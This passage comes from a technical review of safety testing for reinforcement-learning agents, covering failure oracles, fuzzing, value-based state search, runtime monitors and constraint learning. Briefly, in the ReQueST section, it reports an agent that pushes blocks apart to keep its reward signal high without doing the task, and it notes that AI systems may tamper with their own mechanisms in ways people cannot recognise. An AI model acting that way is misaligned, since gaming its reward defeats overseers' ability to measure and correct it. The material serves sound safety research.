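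One approach works backwards from the fail states. It marks them, then marks any state where every action can lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. Schmalz and Jain show that this takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, and they doubt that any method has a better worst case. But their test problems have up to 80 whole-number variables with about 70 values each, which allows roughly 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. The program ran out of memory while listing the fail states. With a compressed representation, it got past that step but soon ran out of memory too.

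TarjanSafe, the main algorithm of Jain and colleagues, works forwards from the state in question. It tries an action, examines each possible outcome in the same way, and goes back to try another action if any outcome is unsafe. A loop that never enters a fail state is safe forever, so the agent doesn't have to reach a goal. Such loops are often easy to find, and almost every check in the 2025 experiments took a fraction of a second.

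Schmalz and Jain prove that TarjanSafe's running time can still grow exponentially with the number of states. Their example is a chain of layers with two states in each. The agent moves at random to one of the states in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. TarjanSafe can't record any of these states as safe until it has finished exploring the whole loop, so it explores the same states again along every route. With thirty layers, there are 62 states but more than a billion routes.

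Their own algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly repairs a candidate policy. It follows the candidate from the starting state and looks for states where every action can lead to a known unsafe state. It marks those as unsafe too and changes the decisions that led there. It stops when a complete pass finds nothing unsafe, or when it has marked the starting state as unsafe. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there can't be more passes than states. The running time is therefore at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, which is polynomial.

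iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast on most of the benchmarks from 2025. On a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must avoid obstacles indefinitely, iPI was exponentially faster at confirming that states were safe. For unsafe states there was no significant difference, because TarjanSafe can stop before it has tried all the routes. Trying the learned policy's choices first didn't help, because the order of the actions made little difference and sorting them took extra time.

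All of these algorithms need a model that lists every possible outcome of every action. Many driving simulators can only produce one outcome at a time, so their users need checks that work without such a model. The checks below can show that a failure was avoidable, but they can't prove that a failure was unavoidable.

### Comparing the policy with another, or with itself

One option is to rewind the simulation and try again. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, tested a rule-based driving program at simulated intersections. After each collision they went back two seconds, an interval based on human reaction times, and looked for settings of the same program that would have avoided it. If 100 attempts failed, they handed the car to a different policy, trained to choose the action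 with the lowest predicted risk of collision. In 15,000 runs of one scene with varied traffic, the program had 235 collisions. New settings avoided 102 of them, the other policy avoided another 53, and neither avoided the remaining 80. In some of the study's unavoidable collisions, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested one.

Two seconds is a reasonable rewind in that simulator, where cars travel at no more than 2 m/s and can stop from that speed in two seconds. It is too short for the braking car, which is 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s two seconds before the collision and can no longer avoid it. The tester would therefore excuse a policy that had made its mistake half a second earlier. A longer rewind would fix this, but Nishiyama and colleagues avoid restarting too early because the run might then go differently. Their count of 80 also depends on how good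 the replacement policy was. It learned the risks from a car that acted at random, and it considered only 30 randomly chosen actions at each step. A better policy might have avoided some of those collisions.

Differential testing runs a second, stronger policy from the same constructed state. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* because they can't inspect their test states individually. A state in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, consists of 66 numbers describing things such as the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Some combinations make the task impossible, and no simple formula identifies them. The team therefore counts a failure only if an independently trained and more reliable policy succeeds from the same state. That success shows the task was possible, which makes it hard to blame the failure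 on the state.

The drawback is that the check discards every state from which both policies fail. Some of those states are impossible, but others may expose a fault that the two policies share, for example because neither encountered a child on a bicycle in training. Shared faults are a particular worry because replacing one policy with the other wouldn't remove them. In random CARLA tests, the policy under test failed 7.2% of the time and the stronger one 2.5%. If the tested policy also failed wherever the stronger one did, the check would discard about 35% of its failures. In the study's two simpler environments, the stronger policies never failed in random tests, so the loss there would be close to zero. But these rates are for random states, and fuzzing searches for harder ones, where the stronger policy may fail much more often.

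A success by the second policy can also mislead if it was due to luck. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a state and the key that fixes all of the simulator's random choices. Using the same key for both policies gives them the same luck and lets anyone repeat the comparison. The comparison still proves less than the guarantee of Jain and colleagues, which covers every possible outcome.

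A third method compares the policy's results on a state and on an easier version of it, so it needs no second policy. Suppose a car gets safely down a road with three obstacles, then crashes on the same road after the tester removes one of them. The driving that worked with three obstacles would also have worked with two, so the crash was avoidable. Eniser, Gros and colleagues introduced this test in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), where they call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one. When outcomes vary by chance, one comparison isn't enough. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues run the policy several times from each state, pair up the runs, and report a bug only if the easier state gives the lower reward in every pair.

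The tester has to know which of two states is easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) works this out automatically for planning problems without random outcomes, and its oracles found bugs much faster than ones that search for a better plan. But the method can't detect a policy that fails consistently. The braking car hits the obstacle from 45 metres at 20 m/s and from every harder state, with less distance or more speed, so comparing these states doesn't expose its fault.

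### States that could not occur

None of these checks shows that a state could exist, because a strong policy may well succeed from a physically impossible one. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents that play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agent sees the current screen and the three before it. A tester who edits the pixels can easily produce four screens that contradict one another, and failure on those is weak evidence of how the agent plays. The team therefore built a version of the game in which they could change the internal state, such as an enemy's position, and let the game draw the screens.

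A state can obey the rules of the game and still be unreachable, meaning no policy can get there from the normal start. The simplest way to make sure a state is reachable is to reach it by playing. Witty and colleagues did this by having the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, recording people's games, and letting another agent play first. Some state generators instead penalise unrealistic states, which makes them less likely but doesn't exclude them.

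There is a good case for ignoring failures from unreachable states, because they cause no harm, add nothing to the failure rate in service, and take up engineers' time. But whether a state is reachable depends on the environment the tester has in mind. The braking car can only hold its speed or brake, so if it always starts at 15 m/s or less, no policy can bring it to 20 m/s. The state that exposed its fault is unreachable in training but becomes routine once the owner takes the car onto a faster road.

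The Amidar agents were sensitive to much smaller changes. When Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the start, which never happens in the real game, the agent's reward fell about tenfold. When they moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still. To check that the altered games were playable, they trained a new agent on each of five alterations. Four of these earned between 74% and 94% of the normal reward. The fifth, trained with one to four enemies removed, earned only 14%, even though removing enemies should make the game easier. In a differential test, an agent that weak would probably have led the tester to discard many real failures.

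If a state is unreachable, the tester needs to know what would have to change for it to occur, and how likely that change is. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing alterations that match the variation expected in deployment. Testers face the same questions when they give a language-model agent an invented transcript.

### When the constraint is wrong

So far, this report has taken the safety constraint as given. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), an oracle can be a direct translation of a safety property or a comparison, such as checking whether a driving network behaves consistently when a sunny road becomes a rainy one. Testers often use whatever failure flag the simulator provides. In the CARLA tests by Kang and colleagues, a "crash" includes failing to reach the destination within 200 steps, so a car that arrives late because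 it waited for a pedestrian is counted as having crashed. *EAST* would record the late arrival as an ordinary failure.

A written rule can draw finer distinctions. To exclude collisions that weren't the car's fault, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules in mathematical form. The rules define a minimum safe distance and how a car must respond once it is too close. The search then counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. In most of the collisions found this way, the car had broken them for over a quarter of the time. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

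The verdict of such a rule depends on the values it assumes. For a stationary obstacle and no reaction delay, the safe distance is v²/(2a), where a is the car's braking deceleration. The crossing tests assumed about 6.9 m/s², which gives 29 metres at 20 m/s. The braking car manages only 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres, so the rule would still classify the car as safe at the moment of the car's fault. The researchers warn that industrial users should choose these values with care. Blame also differs from avoidability, since a cautious driver can often avoid a collision that the rules would blame on someone else.

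Human judgement is another possible oracle, but it varies with the conditions of the test. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) compared people's safety ratings with a simulator's out-of-bounds measure, which fails a car for leaving its lane. People rated passing runs as safer than failing ones, but their ratings did not vary in proportion to the measure. They also rated runs as safer when they could control the car's speed.

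The most serious error is a constraint that leaves out a real danger, because the search for a safe alternative uses the same constraint. Suppose the braking car can swerve, and the constraint only forbids hitting the obstacle. From 35 metres at 20 m/s, the algorithm may find that driving onto the pavement avoids the collision. It would then label the state safe and the failure avoidable, and fault the policy for staying on the road. Nishiyama and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they chose their replacement policy. Simply braking as hard as possible would have prevented some collisions but could have caused others from behind.

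People who review passing runs as well as failing ones may notice what the constraint omits. Tightening the constraint to count near misses as failures is less reliable. When Nishiyama and colleagues replayed near misses from one of their scenes, they found many in which the tested car had correctly given way to a car that turned without slowing down.

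## Can a policy's own estimates of danger reveal its unsafe states?

A test oracle judges a failure after the tester has produced one, but it doesn't help the tester choose which states to try. The policy's own value function might help, because where collisions carry a large penalty, a low value estimate should indicate danger. Reading the estimate takes one pass through a network and requires neither simulation nor the record of past failures needed to train a failure predictor. However, if a policy fails because it misjudges a state, its value estimate for that state may also be wrong.

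### Generating the states an agent rates worst

If a car's state consists of two numbers, a tester can check the value estimates across a grid of states. An agent that plays from images has too many possible inputs for that, and nearly all of them are noise. Adjusting an image pixel by pixel to lower the value doesn't work either, because it produces patterns that push the network's output to an extreme but look nothing like the game. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided these problems by searching only among images that another network could generate.

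That network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a game frame s into a code of 100 numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into a frame ŝ. The team trained it on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play to minimise

loss(s) = P(s, ŝ) + η·‖Q(s) − Q(ŝ)‖² + κ·D

P is the error in rebuilding the frame, with extra weight on the pixels that most affect the agent's decision. The middle term penalizes differences between the agent's outputs for the real and rebuilt frames. D keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and η and κ are small weights.

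The extra weight in P matters because important details can be tiny. The ball in Pong covers a few pixels, and an ordinary autoencoder tends to blur it away. The Pong agent scored 14 on real frames, 14 on frames rebuilt with the full method, and −8 on frames rebuilt with an ordinary autoencoder. In Q*bert, another Atari game, the score fell from 64 on real frames to 31 with the full method, so the rebuilt frames still lacked something the agent relied on.

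To build a test state, the tester leaves both networks fixed and adjusts the code x by gradient descent to minimise

E(x) = T(Q(g(x))) + α·R(x)

Here g(x) is the image decoded from x, T is a target that the tester chooses, and R penalises codes unlike those from training. One target makes the value of the best action as low as possible, which should give states with no good way out. Its opposite makes the value of the worst action as high as possible. A third target widens the gap between the best and worst actions, to find critical states where the choice matters greatly. Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so the researchers replace the highest value with a weighted average of all the values q₁, …, qₘ:

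soft maximum = Σ qᵢ·exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

A larger β brings this average closer to the true maximum.

In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, Rupprecht and colleagues searched, for each action in turn, for states in which the agent gave that action a high value. For every action, many of the resulting images showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low, so the agent had evidently not learned why it should surface. The team then watched several ordinary games and found that the agent died mainly of suffocation. Watching enough games could also have revealed the problem, but a handful of images were enough to identify the cause. In a driving simulator, images built to make an agent favour braking mostly contained cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which revealed a habit of braking for no reason.

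A person had to recognise the danger in each of these images. The agent mistakenly gave high values to the wrong actions at low oxygen, and those values were useful only because someone who knew the game looked at them. The study reports no failure counts for these flaws, so it can't show how many more failures the method finds than random testing.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

A value function mixes danger with everything else the agent is rewarded for. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. This method tests a learned reward model before any agent acts on it. The model rates each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.

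ReQueST first learns a simulator from recorded exploration of the environment. It generates imaginary trajectories in this simulator, a person labels every step, and ReQueST retrains four neural networks on all the labels collected so far. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the ratings. A planning agent then uses the networks' average prediction as its reward. The person may therefore see and correct the networks' errors about safety before those errors cause an accident.

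Each imaginary trajectory τ maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the learned simulator and J is an acquisition function, a score for how useful the person's labels would be. The method uses four acquisition functions in turn. The table gives typical results in two of the test problems, a navigation task on a square map and a car-racing game.

| What J rewards | Navigation task | Racing game |
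|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | edges of the goal and of a trap | car slowing down at the edge of the road |
| High predicted reward | at first a corner beyond the goal, later the goal | car following the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | inside the trap | car leaving the road as fast as possible |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | corners of the map | car standing still |

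The high-reward trajectories are meant to expose states whose reward the networks overestimate. In the navigation task, the early examples led up and to the right across neutral ground to the goal, and the networks predicted even higher reward further in that direction. An agent trained on those predictions would have run past the goal into the corner. The high-reward search led to that corner, and the simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error.

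The weight λ sets how realistic a trajectory has to be. With λ at zero, the search can produce states that could never follow one another, which may be informative but hard for a person to judge. A very high λ confines the search to ordinary behaviour. Zero worked best for navigation, and an intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. In the racing game, even high values gave incomprehensible videos, so the team started each trajectory from a real frame and forced every later frame to follow from the learned simulator.

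In the navigation task, the agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

But the researchers designed this task as a sanity check that ReQueST should pass. They wrote the simulator by hand, and with λ at zero a trajectory could jump from the start to any point on the map, including the trap. When they tested the navigation and digit models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. The racing game is better evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the other methods there even with identical training and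 test conditions. With the other methods, the car rarely left the road, so the reward models had few unsafe examples to learn from. Leaving out the low-reward trajectories lowered ReQueST's performance in this game more than leaving out any other kind. In all three tasks, a program with access to the right answers stood in for the user.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced that program with people. Their agent had to collect apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, and one contractor spent 10 hours rating short imagined clips by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The team kept only the high-reward and low-reward searches. Training caused between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning,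 and all of them were contractors' slips while exploring. A standard agent fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal the agent received, and touching a block counted as unsafe. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without any apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task. The contractor's ratings came from outside the reward channel, so moving the blocks could not change them.

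### Grouping states by value

Value estimates can also serve as a way to sort states. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced STARLA, which puts two states in the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d is the width of a bucket. With d = 1 and two actions, a state with values 4.2 and 3.7 is grouped with a state with values 4.9 and 3.1, but not with one with values 4.2 and 2.9. The argument for grouping them is that an agent that gives two states the same values has learned to treat them alike.

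STARLA trains a classifier to predict whether a run will end in a violation, based on the groups the run passes through. The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the group width, d. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and must not leave the track, a width of 0.01 gave 146,840 groups, and the classifier was right only 63% of the time because hardly any group came up often enough to learn from. A width of 1 gave 1,035 groups and 97% accuracy. A width of 100 left only four groups, and accuracy fell to 77%.

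A genetic algorithm then generates new runs by altering and recombining old ones. It favours runs with a low reward, a high predicted chance of violation, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives. To recombine two runs, it cuts both at states in the same group and joins the start of one to the end of the other. The join may be physically impossible, so the researchers run the final candidates and discard any that the agent can't reproduce. During this check, they sometimes replace the simulator's state with the stored one. They justify this by the similarity of the two states, but it makes the replay less faithful.

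With the same number of runs, STARLA found 2,367 failing runs in Cart-Pole and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. These gains of 32% and 19% are far smaller than the speed-ups from failure predictors in the humanoid tests. Failures were also common, with about a third of the random Cart-Pole runs failing. If the runs used to start the search count towards the budget, the gains shrink to 25% and 11%.

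The standard Cart-Pole reward also explains why the values aren't enough without the classifier. The agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, and the run ends if the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. A low value therefore means that the run will probably end soon, for either reason. Only leaving the track breaks the safety constraint, and the classifier learns from labelled runs to distinguish the two endings.

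*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) used the same grouping to monitor an agent while it runs. At each step, a set of decision trees estimates the probability of a violation from the groups visited so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%. Across 1,000 test runs per task, it predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain Car, with 11 and 2 false alarms respectively. On a simulated motorway with other traffic, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. The motorway warnings came about three steps before the collision on average, compared with more than 100 steps in Cart-Pole. Counting visits to each group, instead of only recording whether a run visited it, improved the motorway predictions later in a run but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

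*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents the two methods as complementary, with STARLA for use before deployment and SMARLA afterwards. But both depend on the values the agent assigns to states, so neither can distinguish a dangerous state from a harmless one if the agent gives them the same values.

### When the policy misjudges the danger

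Suppose the braking car's reward is −100 for a collision and zero otherwise. The finished policy never crashes at speeds up to 15 m/s, so the correct value of every state it meets in ordinary runs is zero. A network fitted to those zeros will probably also estimate a value near zero at 45 metres and 20 m/s, where the true value is −100. Such an estimate would not direct a search for low values to that state.

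Even if the network gave the exact value of following this policy, that would solve only part of the problem. The tester would find the collisions at 20 m/s but couldn't tell avoidable ones from unavoidable ones, because both would have a value of −100. The search for critical states would fail too. At 41 metres the car can still stop, but a single decision to brake doesn't save it if it then returns to its usual policy. Braking and holding speed are therefore both worth −100, so the gap between their values is zero.

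Q-learning, which trained the agents in STARLA and SMARLA, instead estimates the value of an action if every later action is the best one. With exact estimates, braking at 41 metres would be worth zero. At 40 metres, where holding speed is fatal, the gap would be 100. But an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate would then brake in time. If the penalty for a violation outweighs everything else in the reward, such an agent commits a fault only where its estimates rank the actions wrongly, and those are the decisions a tester most wants to find. The estimates can still help there if they are low for every action, even in the wrong order.

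Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in their driving simulator, where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming, then generated the states that the agent rated worst. The images showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to treat pedestrians as a danger. When they moved it to a version of the simulator in which people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

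The images led to the discovery, but only because someone who expected pedestrians noticed that there were none. The agent's value estimates may not be the reason they were missing. The image generator learned from the same careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw a person stepping in front of a moving car, whatever value the agent would have given that scene. Only the test with distracted pedestrians established that the agent was dangerous.

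A policy's value estimates can also fail to reveal a danger that the reward leaves out. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that gets more reward for arriving sooner and therefore ignores stop signs. Its value estimates for those episodes would correctly predict a high reward.

SMARLA may also encounter a state whose values place it in a group that never appeared in the monitor's training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent whenever this happened but chose to ignore such groups, because they were few and the predictions were still good without them. That is reasonable when the test runs resemble the training runs. If the braking car moved to a faster road, the monitor would raise no alarm at 20 m/s, because the car's values would either match a familiar safe group or form a new one that the monitor ignored.

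### Disagreement, novelty and outside labels

A common remedy is to train several networks and look for states where they disagree. ReQueST measures disagreement by how far each network's prediction is from the average prediction (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If one of two networks gives a 90% chance that a state is unsafe and the other gives 10%, the score is 0.37. If both give 1%, the score is zero, even if the state is dangerous. The four networks in ReQueST learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights. Four value networks trained on the car's collision-free runs could easily agree that 20 m/s is safe. Reddy and colleagues say that the uncertainty of neural networks is hard to estimate, which is partly why they also search for novel states.

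Searching for novel states depends less on the network's judgement. The braking car has never travelled at 20 m/s, so a search for states far from the training data could lead there, but it could also lead to many harmless or impossible states. In the racing game, the most novel behaviour was standing still, because the recorded cars were nearly always moving. With λ at zero, the search led to the blank area outside the map. In the digit task, novel images soon became repetitive, and after enough labels the reward model learned better without them.

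Searching for states that maximise both predicted reward and novelty looks more promising for this problem. Reddy and colleagues mention this combination of acquisition functions but didn't test it. The search would target states that have high predicted reward and are absent from the network's training data, which describes the car at 20 m/s much better than either criterion alone.

The surest remedy is to check states independently of the network's own estimates, which a tester with a good simulator can do by running rollouts. The value estimate then determines only the order in which the tester tries states, so a false alarm wastes one rollout, but a dangerous state that the estimate misses may never be tested. It therefore makes sense to choose some states without using the policy's estimates, just as a tester who uses importance sampling draws some starts from the ordinary distribution.

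Without a simulator, people have to judge whether a state is unsafe, and they may not be able to. Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognise an unsafe state or one close to it. They point out that some dangers come without warning, such as when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor and everything is fine until the grip opens. They also expect that future AI systems may tamper with their own mechanisms in ways people can't recognise. The clips that the learned simulator generates must also be accurate. If it wrongly shows the braking car stopping in time, even a careful person will label the clip safe.

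### What safe demonstrations can teach

People can also show what is safe by doing the task. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint they follow from these demonstrations. If some behaviour would have earned more reward but the demonstrators never showed it, the method treats it as forbidden. A tester might hope to use the learned constraint as a test oracle that doesn't depend on the policy's own value estimates.

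*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, this procedure learns the set of states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure. If the expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree, this set covers more than the trees themselves, because it also includes the states from which the expert could no longer avoid hitting one. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube, and it corresponds to the unsafe states defined earlier.

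The argument starts from the fact that an expert who never crashes also never enters a state where a crash is inevitable. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same whether the expert is avoiding the trees or the whole tube. In the proof, the procedure compares how often an unconstrained learner visits a state s with how often the expert does:

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

The learner visits every state sometimes, but the expert never visits the tube, so c is infinite there. If the expert's behaviour is varied enough to reach every other state occasionally, c is finite everywhere else, and the forbidden set is exactly the tube.

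For the braking car, the procedure would learn the region d < v²/10, where it is too late to brake. The fault in a run is the last decision before the car enters this region, so a tester who knew the region could find the fault without the search algorithms that need a complete model of the environment.

However, the region is specific to one car. With brakes of 8 m/s² instead of 5, a car at 20 m/s needs only 25 metres to stop. A constraint learned from the weaker car would forbid the stronger one from being 30 metres away at that speed, even though it could stop with 5 metres to spare. Conversely, a constraint learned from the stronger car would allow the weaker one to be 30 metres away, where a collision is already certain. Qadri and colleagues warn that learned constraints transfer poorly for this reason. They add that earlier studies often used very agile systems, which can turn or stop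 almost at once. The tube is then barely larger than the obstacle, so the difference is easy to miss.

The test of the theory used a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle, with about 200 navigation tasks for each of two versions of the car. The learned regions resembled the tubes computed by a standard solver, and the region was larger for the less agile car. The demonstrators were trained policies, and the errors came partly from areas these policies had rarely visited.

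An exact version of the method forbids any state that the learner visits and the expert doesn't, whatever the expert's reason. If every demonstrator stays below 15 m/s, it would mark 20 m/s as unsafe even on an empty road. The car's value network makes the opposite error and treats the unfamiliar speed as safe. States where the two disagree would be good candidates for a rollout, though in practice a network fitted to the demonstrations might also extrapolate, which would hide the disagreement.

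### Asking a language model what it would do

A tester usually has no value function to read for a language-model agent, but can ask the agent what it would do if, for example, it found a colleague's password in a folder. The answer is easy to get but is only a prediction, because the model gives it in a conversation about a hypothetical case, whereas it would choose the action in the middle of a task, after a long transcript. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a request can greatly change behaviour, so an accurate answer about one description may be wrong for another.

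To check the predictions, the tester has to put the model in the same situations and compare what it does with what it predicted. The share of actual failures that it predicted is more informative than overall accuracy, because a model that behaves safely in 99% of the situations can score 99% by always predicting safe behaviour. It also helps to ask a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same descriptions. If the second model does equally well, the first model's answers may reflect general knowledge of how language models behave rather than special access to its own workings.

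Rare failures are harder still. If a model deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 attempts, its most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that it won't delete the wrong file on the next attempt. The tester would have to ask for a probability instead, and would need tens of thousands of runs to check it.

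## How do search methods find failing states, and does retraining on them help?

Testers have to run the policy from a state to find out whether it fails there, even when a value estimate can flag the state as dangerous. Search methods use the result of each run to choose the next state. Most treat the policy as a black box, so the tester needs a simulator and a test oracle but no value function or training records. Testers can then train the policy on the failing states they find, although this doesn't always make it safer.

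### The fuzzing loop

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, brought fuzzing to trained policies with a loop that later methods have built on:

1. Draw starting states at random from those the environment allows. These are the seeds. Run the policy from each one and record its total reward.
2. Run the policy again from a slightly altered copy of each seed. The change in reward, divided by the size of the alteration, is the seed's sensitivity.
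3. Pick a seed, with probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alter it slightly. This is a mutation. Check that the new state is valid.
4. Run the policy from the new state for a fixed number of steps.
5. If the run ends in a crash, save the state as a failure. If the run is safe but earns less reward than the run from the parent seed, add the new state to the pool of seeds. Then go back to step 3.

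The braking car shows how this loop can reach a failure that none of its initial seeds contains. Suppose the score is the distance left when the car stops, and every initial seed starts more than 30 metres from the obstacle at 15 m/s or less. From just over 30 metres away, the car stops about 30 − v²/10 metres short of the obstacle, which is 7.5 metres at 15 m/s. A mutation to 14 m/s leaves 10.4 metres, so the loop discards it. A mutation to 16 m/s leaves 4.4 metres, so it becomes a new seed. Further mutations can reach 17 m/s, which leaves 1.1 metres, and then 18 m/s, at which the car hits the obstacle. Choosing seeds by sensitivity speeds up the search. An extra 1 m/s shortens the remaining distance by about 3 metres at 15 m/s but only about 1 metre at 5 m/s, so the loop picks the faster seed about three times as often.

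To guide the search, the score has to change before a crash happens. With a reward of −100 for a collision and zero otherwise, every safe run scores the same, so no mutation scores lower than its parent until one crashes. Every seed also has a sensitivity of zero, so the loop cannot rank fast cars above slow ones.

Pang and colleagues alter only the start of a run, because editing a later moment could produce a sequence that would not occur in a real drive. They judge a run by whether it ends in a crash, not by whether the policy makes odd decisions. In 1,000 ten-second runs of a driving agent, they forced the steering hard to one side at random moments. Changing one decision in 100 never caused a collision, and changing half of them caused one in only 11.5% of runs.

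### Boundary states

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues find dangerous states without running the policy under test. Their program uses depth-first search to try to complete a level of Super Mario Bros. It takes one action after another, and when Mario dies, it backs up one state and tries a different action. When every action from a state has failed, it backs up further. The route that eventually reaches the end of the level becomes the reference trace.

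The states where the search had to backtrack are the useful ones for testing. Tappler's team calls a state bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. A boundary state is not itself bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state, so this is where a policy can commit a fault. The braking car at 40 metres and 20 m/s is in a boundary state because braking saves it and holding speed doesn't.

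If outcomes depend on chance, trying an action once may not show all its possible outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, the program has to try the action at least log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) times. For a probability of 10% and a confidence of 90%, that is 22 tries.

In the simplest test, the agent takes control at a boundary state on the reference trace. Two variations test more states. One moves this handover a few steps earlier or later. The other goes back k steps and tries every sequence of k actions before the handover, so five possible actions and k = 2 give 25 tests per boundary state.

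An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the simple tests, while one with the largest set of actions failed about 38%. Giving the agent control slightly off the boundary revealed failures at places where the simple test had shown none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents had taken days on a cluster. Because the states don't depend on the agent, a tester can reuse them for every new version. But they cover only the hazards along one route, and the method needs a task that a simple search can solve. The failure rates were measured in deliberately dangerous situations, not ordinary play.

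### Searching for new behaviour

A loop that keeps only lower-scoring states can find the same weakness over and over. Most of the later methods therefore reward novelty, which they measure in different ways.

MDPFuzz estimates how likely a run would be if it resembled the earlier ones. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it calculates

density = p(s₀) · [p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀)] · [p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁)] · …

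where two statistical models supply the probability densities of single states and of consecutive pairs. The Markov property is what allows the formula to use pairs instead of whole runs. A run with a density below a threshold counts as new, and its starting state joins the pool even if the reward did not fall. In one illustration, the threshold is 0.01 and a new run has a density of 0.008. Once the models have learned from it, its density rises to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new. The calculation takes a quarter of a second, while comparing a run directly with 1,000 stored ones takes almost a minute.

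Pang and colleagues reported that density guidance found many more crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found the opposite. The original code had serious errors. In one task it stored the final state of each run as a seed instead of the first, and in another about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. After Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected these errors, the loop without density guidance found more crashes in three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote the program from scratch and ran each method for 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The loop without density guidance found at least as many failures in every task, with 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

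They also noticed that most density values were close to zero or infinite, plausibly because the measure multiplies hundreds of ratios. As a result, it hardly distinguishes one run from another. Both versions still beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, a lunar lander that failed from about 0.5% of starts, all three methods did equally well, even though the failures were concentrated in patches, which should have given a guided search an advantage.

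CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, introduced, measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first, T, has random weights that never change. The second, P, learns to copy T's output on every state the search visits. The novelty of a state is the copying error:

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

P copies accurately only on states like those it has trained on, so a high average error over a run means that the search has rarely reached similar states. CureFuzz then favours seeds that are likely to produce either a crash or something new. The error measures novelty only relative to the search, so a state that is new to CureFuzz may have been routine in the policy's training.

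Other methods change how the tester generates runs or which runs it finishes. One trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples, on normal behaviour. It then trains the model further to favour runs that end in unfamiliar states. The model creates new test cases instead of altering old ones. SeqDivFuzz compares each run in progress with earlier runs and stops it if it looks repetitive, which leaves more simulation time for other runs.

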